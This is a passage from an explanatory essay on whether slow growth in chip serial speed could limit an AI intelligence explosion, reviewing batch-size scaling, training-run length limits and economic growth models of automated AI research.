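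Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to start with small batches and enlarge them during training. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than before with 43% fewer updates. With enough chips to process the larger batches in the same time, the run would be about 1.75 times as fast.

The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defined it as the batch size at which training takes 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depended heavily on the amount of data but very little on the size of the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining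 Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' result as

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

where D and the batch size are both in tokens. For 100 billion tokens, this is about 3.4 million tokens per batch and 30,000 updates. A hundred times as much data allows batches about 8.7 times as large, so the number of updates rises only about 11-fold. Frontier runs are much larger than the experiments behind this formula, and Merrill and colleagues' plateau suggests that the growth may not continue.

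### How delays limit a training run

If every update takes some minimum time, the number of updates sets a minimum length for the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, assumed that each matrix multiplication, including communication between chips, takes at least 9 microseconds. An update involves two multiplications per layer on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. With 100 layers, that makes 400 multiplications in a row:

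400 × 9 µs = 3.6 ms per update

The run with 2.5 million updates would therefore take at least two and a half hours, with unlimited chips.

The same reasoning limits how large a run can finish in three months. By the usual rule of thumb for the best use of computing power, a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens. The shortest possible run is then

time = (20N / b) × 4·L·t

where b is the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers and t the delay per multiplication. With a batch of 4 million tokens, three months is enough for a model with about 430 trillion parameters, which takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. The limit grows with the square of the batch size and of the time available, and it quadruples if the delay halves.

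Engineers run into other problems earlier. Moving data between chips takes up more and more of the time as they divide a run more finely, so the chips spend less of their time calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the largest three-month run under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Largest three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100 chips, used efficiently | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Only delays matter, chips used efficiently | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
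| Only delays matter, chips mostly idle if necessary | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| A tenth of the delay and faster links between all chips, used efficiently | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| H100 chips, with batch sizes growing much faster as runs get larger | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

They warn that these figures could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The last row is higher than the third because larger batches mean fewer updates. Replacing 4 million tokens in the formula with the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues later measured also raises the absolute limit, about 18-fold, to roughly 4 × 10³² FLOP.

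At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, so a company would have run out of money before delays made a three-month run impossible. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the largest at the time, was also far below the limit for using hardware efficiently. By the paper's formula, a company could have finished it in about a week with 14 times as many H100s as a three-month run would need.

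Frontier training runs take months because companies have a limited number of chips and want to train the best model they can with them, not because the updates have to happen in order. Faster clocks would shorten a run by letting each chip do more work in the same time, but adding chips would shorten it too. With the same chips, a run of a given size gets shorter only if training becomes more efficient.

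### Waiting for reinforcement-learning episodes

Delays can be much longer in *reinforcement learning*, which usually follows the main training run. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores each attempt (an *episode*), and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. If each update has to wait for episodes that last an hour, the model gets at most 24 updates a day, or 2,160 in 90 days. An hour is a million times the 3.6 ms minimum for an ordinary update.

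Running more episodes at once produces a larger batch but doesn't make any episode shorter. Engineers can start new episodes before the slowest ones finish, or train the model on part of an episode. The model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, or from incomplete results, and either can make the updates less reliable.

The length of an episode depends on the task. Faster text generation shortens the reasoning, but an episode may also involve compiling a program, running tests or training another model. Some of that work runs in a single thread on ordinary processors, whose single-thread speed now grows by only about 10% a year. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is therefore one of the areas where slow growth in serial speed could hold back AI progress most directly. Serial speed would matter less if AI systems could learn to do long tasks mainly by training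 on short ones.

### How long frontier runs take

In July 2025, Epoch AI analysed 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that the length of training runs had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. In Epoch AI's broader data on notable models since 2010, the factor was 1.2 a year. Companies were using longer runs to get more computation out of the chips they had. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

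Epoch expected this to stop, because a company that starts a run too early commits itself to methods and chips that will soon be out of date. Suppose the release date is fixed and better methods and chips make each month of training more productive at an exponential rate g. Starting the run at time s gives a result proportional to

e^(gs) × (release date − s)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post that disputes the model, works through this calculation and gets 42.6 months if only hardware improves. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computation a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. Together these make g about 1.4 a year, so no run should last longer than 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If the trend continued, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, or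 between August 2025 and September 2029 allowing for the uncertainty.

The model also implies that runs should get shorter if AI progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest sensible run would be about a month. This estimate assumes smooth progress, which may be unrealistic during a takeoff, but it is a reason not to treat today's run lengths as fixed. A one-month run would, however, use only about an eighth as much computation as an 8.6-month run on the same chips.

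More than a year after Epoch's analysis, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs "can currently take 3 months or more". The group includes academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes that could hold back a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, but they say there is no direct evidence of how much such processes would slow it. If every new generation needed a three-month run, a six-month takeoff would have time for only two generations, though each could still be a large improvement on the last.

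### Ways to avoid a long run

After the main training run, developers can keep improving a model with more reinforcement learning, better tools, or software that helps it plan and check its work. Some of these changes take hours or days. Chan and colleagues consider this approach a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. If it depends on reinforcement learning with long episodes, it also has serial delays.

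More efficient training could also shorten runs. At Epoch's estimated rate of improvement, a company could match the results of a 90-day run in 30 days a year later, using the same chips. Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate, a doubling of efficiency every four and a half months, which would cut the run to 14 days. So far, companies have generally used such gains to train better models instead of finishing sooner. Part of the measured improvement may also depend on growth in computing power, so efficiency might improve more slowly if the stock of chips stopped growing.

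Researchers can also test ideas on small models and use only the best ones in a full run. Training data normally grows in proportion to model size, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation to train. A cluster that needs 90 days for the full model could train the small one in 13 minutes, or a hundred of them at once in about 22 hours. OpenAI already used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

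This works only if results from small models predict results from large ones. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size followed much the same pattern in their two models, one of which had seven times as many parameters as the other. But the transformer's advantage is fairly small at low levels of computation and large at high ones, so researchers who tested it only on tiny models might have underestimated it. To test ideas like that, somebody eventually has to do a large training run and wait for the result.

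AI systems have become much better at speeding up small training runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests its models by having them speed up the code for training a small model. They made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is good evidence that AI can save researchers time when an experiment uses inefficient code.

A 52-fold speedup on a small training run doesn't mean that AI can speed up a frontier run as much. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier runs, so there is less left to improve. A small run also avoids most of the problems of coordinating thousands of chips. If a frontier run already uses 40% of its chips' maximum arithmetic speed, better code for the same calculation can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up much more than that, an AI would have to find a way of training that needs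 less calculation, and then show that it still works in a large model.

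## Growth models in which takeoff happens on a fixed stock of chips

If an AI system finds a way to train or run models with less computation, its developer can get more research out of the chips it already has. The developer could use the freed computation to run more or better AI systems as researchers, which could then look for further savings. This loop needs neither new chips nor faster ones, so a fast takeoff driven by it would show that Claim A is false. Economists and AI researchers have built several growth models of the loop. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research depends on large experiments.

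### How many researchers the existing chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could already run millions of AI researchers, if the AI systems were good enough. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs lasting up to eight hours, or one working day:

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

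If the number of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than current ones, and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research and none for its customers.

Better software enlarges this workforce. If a new method halves the computation needed for each token, the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

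### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality with a formula that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. Doubling research labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

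Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on A. If the software improves by becoming cheaper to run, doubling A doubles the number of researchers. If it improves by becoming cheaper to train, the company gets more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises E in proportion to A, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA for some constant k, so with c = k^λ,

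dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

The *returns to research effort*, r, are λ/β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

The same formula can be used to estimate r from the years when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is 1.5, research labour has to grow by two-thirds of a doubling each time the software doubles to keep progress steady. Under full automation, research labour doubles each time the software does, so progress speeds up.

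### How the 17 months come about

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which they take as the current doubling time for training efficiency.

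For progress to become ten times faster, the software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounding this up to nine doublings gives a total of

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, as much progress as now takes a year would take about five weeks. The formula also gives the path in between:

| Months after full automation | Speed of progress | Time for the next doubling at that speed | Software quality |
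|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 4.5 months | 1× |
| 9.5 | 2× | 2.3 months | 6× |
| 15.2 | 5× | 27 days | 62× |
| 17.1 | 10× | 14 days | 370× |
| 18.8 | 100× | 1.4 days | 130,000× |

The doubling times form a geometric series, as in the 1996 speed explosion, but each doubling takes 76% as long as the last instead of half as long. Most of the improvement again comes near the end, with software improving about sixfold in the first nine and a half months and another sixtyfold in the next seven and a half.

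The formula reaches infinity after 19 months, which can't happen. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 at some point because of computational and physical limits, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

The last rows of the table also assume that new AI systems start work as soon as somebody discovers how to improve them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord studies what happens when there is a delay. He calls the time to go around the feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. For example, if a new generation takes over once a month, each one can improve the software by a larger factor than the last, though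 never by an infinite one. A fast takeoff doesn't require infinite growth, so a fixed generation time of a few weeks wouldn't rule it out.

The value of λ is surprising. At 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow down very slightly. That may be too harsh a test, because steady past growth reveals the ratio of λ to β but not the two numbers separately. A lower λ could come with a lower β and leave r unchanged. It would still delay the takeoff. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and gives the time until progress is ten times faster:

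| | r = 1.2 | r = 1.39 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 72 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| λ = 1 | 37 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| λ = 1.4 | 27 months | 17 months | 11 months |

So even if r is above 1, the model allows anything from a takeoff within a year to one that takes six years to start.

### How reliable the estimates of r are

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on the three subfields. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the 90% credible intervals for the subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data are compatible with progress that fades after full automation.

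One reason the true value may be lower is that AI researchers had more computing power every year over the period the data covers. Bigger experiments and training runs probably account for some of the gains that are credited to researchers in the estimates, and those gains would be missing on a fixed stock of chips.

Some software improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that first appeared in July and was revised in September, illustrate this with an extreme case in which

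capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until T grows. If real algorithms behaved like this, a takeoff on fixed chips would soon stop.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their computing power kept growing, and they had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

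Other problems would make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the main training run and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Errors in measuring research labour could bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Suppose software quality quadrupled while the number of authors doubled, so that r appears to be 2. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true amount of labour quadrupled, r was only 1. The data also don't match the model, because the estimates measure how much compute developers need to train AI systems, while the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how much compute they need to run them.

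### Whether experiments would hold research back

The r model leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a similar growth formula but lets research effort depend on both labour and computing power. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power.

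If σ is above 1, labour and chips are *substitutes*, and enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips. The condition for explosive growth is then λ > β, as before. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and extra labour helps only up to a point, as extra bakers would in a bakery with ten ovens. Research effort then has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a human team of constant size would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

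They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the estimate uses total computation available for research as the input, and the other uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models.

| Sample or method | σ with total computation | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
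| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Negative values are impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, although the 0.89 in the last row is just across the threshold.

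The same history can produce both answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. But suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much computation as before. An experiment at that scale now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and each researcher still gets the same number of them. The companies haven't replaced experiments with labour at all, so σ is 0.

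The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time could make both wrong. This problem is more serious for the second estimate, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

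### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson had answered a more general form of the objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch had pointed out that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, and argued that a similar value in AI research would soon end a software-driven intelligence explosion. Davidson used the standard formula for combining two inputs to find the maximum speed of progress with unlimited labour and a fixed amount of computing power. If both inputs have equal weight,

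maximum speed = 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present speed

| σ | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | 102× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | No maximum |

At Epoch's value, progress could become at most five or six times faster, however many AI researchers there were and however well they thought. Davidson thought a maximum below 10× was implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, because with unlimited expert labour a company could design each experiment better, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all its code. He therefore expected a σ between about 0.83 and 1. His judgement was based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepted that a sceptic could defend a low maximum.

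Davidson also had more specific reasons to distrust figures from manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one, and the median answer was six times. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson thought AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

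Davidson also pointed out that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Sceptics can respond that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that those models grow at the same time. Davidson answered that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the previous ten years, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. This is a good argument against treating such experiments as a strict requirement. It is weaker evidence that they don't matter, because the number of researchers was growing quickly and could have made up for the loss.

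Davidson listed his reasons roughly from least to most important. The last was that developers may be able to improve AI without large experiments, for example by writing better software around existing models or by using models to produce data for further training. The objection succeeds only if a shortage of chips rules out every such method, since one that still works could be enough.

Davidson put the probability of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 10–40%, even with limited computing power. He meant at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute combines the amount of computing power with algorithmic efficiency.

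The dispute is about the amount of computing power, and serial speed has no separate role in it. A company short of chips for experiments could double its computing power by doubling its number of chips, at the same clock speed. If σ is close to zero, a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips is unlikely, which weakens one argument for Claim B. A σ near zero wouldn't establish Claim A, though, because more chips might remove the bottleneck just as well as faster ones would.

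### Feedback between different kinds of progress

A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself may still accelerate when combined with another. Cunningham and colleagues consider software that lets models be trained with less compute and software that lets them run with less compute. The first produces more capable AI researchers, and the second produces more of them. These researchers then improve both kinds of software.

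Let a be the percentage by which work on training software speeds up when that software gets 1% better, and let b be the corresponding figure for running software. Let c and d be the effects of each kind on work on the other. If a and b are both below 1, neither loop is self-sustaining alone, but together they are if

(1 − a) × (1 − b) < c × d

For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.5, and c and d are both 0.5, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.25. Progress therefore accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, although neither kind of software could produce that acceleration alone.

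*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The stock of chips isn't fixed in the simulation, so it describes a broader and slower process than the r model, but it doesn't need rising serial speed either.

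Some combinations produce only a short burst of growth. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the whole method becomes at most twice as efficient, even if AI cuts that part's computation almost to zero. Cunningham and colleagues call these growth spurts and consider them likely, because AI is better at tasks where it can easily check the result, such as speeding up existing code, than at designing new kinds of model.

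### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the present strength of the loop. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion would need this. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

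- the returns to research effort, which they set at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index
- the number of points gained when training efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is around 6.5

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so one extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Studies at that time didn't show conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

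4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's own impressions and because labour is only one input to research. Technical workers in a separate survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

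The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. That estimate raises the returns to research effort to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a fourfold gain would pass. But research inputs have recently grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the returns to research effort and raise the threshold.

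The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest gains per point are probably larger. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. They cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This shows that automation is spreading quickly, but a company can automate a quarter of its work without speeding up progress much if the remaining three-quarters take as long as before.

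In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, two of the economists call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An experiment by METR suggests that extra AI labour soon runs out of easy improvements. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code people had already worked hard to optimise. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one task, and better models may do better. Still, a company in a takeoff on fixed chips would be in a similar position, with plenty of AI labour and the obvious improvements already made.

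### The same gain from every doubling of researchers

The 17-month calculation depends heavily on assuming that λ stays constant, which means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the number goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10 million to 20 million. The historical data behind the estimates include nothing close to the second case.

Applying the formula to the moment of full automation shows how strong this assumption is. If a company went from thousands of human researchers to millions of equally good AI ones, its research labour would increase about a thousandfold. With λ = 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast (1,000^1.4), and software quality would double in 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. With λ = 1, the doubling would take about three hours. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their calculation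 at today's pace, which leaves out the initial jump in the number of researchers. In Davidson's formula, which includes computing power, the same increase in labour makes progress only 10 to 32 times as fast for σ between 0.83 and 1.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested them on growth of a few per cent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r also falls and could drop below 1 while the software still has plenty of room to improve. A company in that position would gain more from faster-thinking researchers than from more researchers, so serial speed could matter even in a takeoff that began on a fixed stock of chips.

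## How much research can be done at the same time

The r model assumes that every doubling of researchers brings the same gain. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers. The essay summarises his longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

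His argument starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. An economy with twice as many workers, machines and factories can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

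### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to raise its productivity. No matter how many engineers work on the project, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The r model has no such limit, so it allows software quality to double in 12 minutes.

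Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for the tools and methods that let more research effort be useful at once. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could test many changes on it at the same time. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The amount of research that gets done then depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research effort = min(research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

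If the available tools can absorb 10,000 researchers, a company gains from growing from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, but growing further to a million adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks that in the past, research inputs were usually scarcer than the tools' capacity to absorb them. If he is right, historical data provide little evidence about how many researchers the tools could have absorbed, because the number of researchers seldom reached that limit.

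Once AI does all the research, there are three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the result of the standard model stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

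The r model gives a rough idea of how fast the ceiling has to rise. Suppose the ceiling is proportional to A^θ, where A is software quality, and limits research from the moment of full automation. For θ up to 1, the growth rate becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λθ−β)

Progress accelerates if θ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. With the values that Chan and colleagues used, the threshold is 0.72. The next table again sets the first doubling at 4.5 months:

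| θ | Rise in the ceiling each time software quality doubles | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 87% | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 74% | 55 months |
| 0.75 | 68% | 12 years |
| 0.72 | 65% | Never |

A fairly small difference in θ can therefore make the difference between a takeoff within two years and no takeoff at all. Trammell says researchers have barely studied this parameter.

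The ceiling matters much less if it starts high enough. In the 17-month calculation, software quality has risen about 370-fold by the time progress is ten times faster. If the ceiling were 370 times the initial research workforce, it would have no effect before then, even if it never rose. For a company that starts with the equivalent of 3,000 researchers, that ceiling would be the equivalent of about 1.1 million.

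### Why AI research can't all happen at once

Even with unlimited chips, a company couldn't run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing all of them with present technology would take a cube more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres on each side.

Even though researchers test only promising designs, a modest number of choices can require many rounds of experiments, one after another. Thirty yes-or-no decisions give about a billion combinations. If the decisions don't affect one another, researchers can settle them all with thirty experiments run at the same time. If the right answer to each depends on the one before, they need thirty rounds, unless they can test all the combinations at once.

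Trammell divides the problem into the serial depth of experiments and the coordination of researchers. Extra chips let a company run more streams of experiments at once, but he says it needs technological advances, "like faster-running chips", to shorten each stream.

This comes close to Claim A, but faster chips are only one way to shorten an experiment. Others include a training method that needs fewer updates and a way to predict a large model's results from a small one. A takeoff that lasts months may not need shorter experiments. In six months, a company can run 26 week-long experiments in a row, or more than 50,000 five-minute ones.

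To coordinate, a million AI researchers have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results, and combine their work. Trammell expects coordination to be much easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the limit on how much research can be done at the same time, but only once.

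Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Athanor* (2026) reports some evidence of this problem in a project where AI agents worked together to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. The agents matched the vendor's own version, but they mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies in different ways.

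### Smarter researchers instead of more of them

Limits on parallel work don't prevent each researcher from getting better. Trammell mentions *research taste*, skill at choosing what to work on and which experiments to run. A researcher with good taste needs fewer experiments, including fewer that must run one after another.

In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, improvements in research taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and measures better taste as an equivalent increase in computing power. Since OpenAI's GPT-5.2, this measure has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under earlier assumptions. Using the new figure raises the share of simulations in which taste alone makes successive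 doublings come sooner from 51% to 88%. However, the simulations assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 will continue, and that rate is based on only a few generations of models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a less favourable result. In its model, efficiency gains act like population growth among AI researchers, because the same chips can run more of them. If AI systems become more capable but no cheaper to run, their population stays fixed, and growth in AI quality eventually fades. This follows partly from an assumption that research capacity can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, so a brilliant researcher never counts for more than a fixed amount of labour. In the AI Futures Model, better judgement can keep multiplying the value of each experiment, so the two models differ mainly on whether exceptional researchers can do what a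 large number of ordinary ones can't.

### A minimum time for each generation

Even if any number of AI researchers could work together, each round of improvement would still take some time. Toby Ord's paper calls this the generation time, and growth depends heavily on whether it can keep shrinking.

If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5. Ord's *Zeno condition* is that the total time is finite. When it holds, capability can reach infinity in a finite time even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount. Otherwise, capability stays finite at every date, however large each improvement is.

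Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. Changes to the software around a model affect only a small part of AI development, so he expects them to stop producing improvements soon if nothing else changes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also gives software the shortest delays and chip production the longest.

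If a generation takes three months and multiplies capability by at most 4, there are four generations a year and the most that capability can grow is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256-fold a year

That rules out infinite growth in a finite time. Whether it rules out a fast takeoff depends on what the number measures. If it measures training efficiency, which now doubles about every 4.5 months, a 256-fold gain in a year is eight doublings instead of 2.7. Progress would be only three times as fast as today, and far short of the 100,000-fold increase in a year that Davidson requires for a software-driven intelligence explosion. But if the number measures how well an AI system does research, a 16-fold gain in six months could take a system from human level to far beyond any person.

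The cap also depends on the gain per generation staying fixed. While one training run is under way, AI researchers can look for improvements to put into the next. If each generation of researchers finds more improvements than the last, the gain grows even though training runs don't get shorter.

| Generation time | Gain per generation | Growth in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4× every time | 256× |
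| 3 months | 4×, 8×, 16×, 32× | 16,384× |
| 3 months | 4×, 16×, 256×, 65,536× | About a billion |
| 1.5 months | 4× every time | 65,536× |
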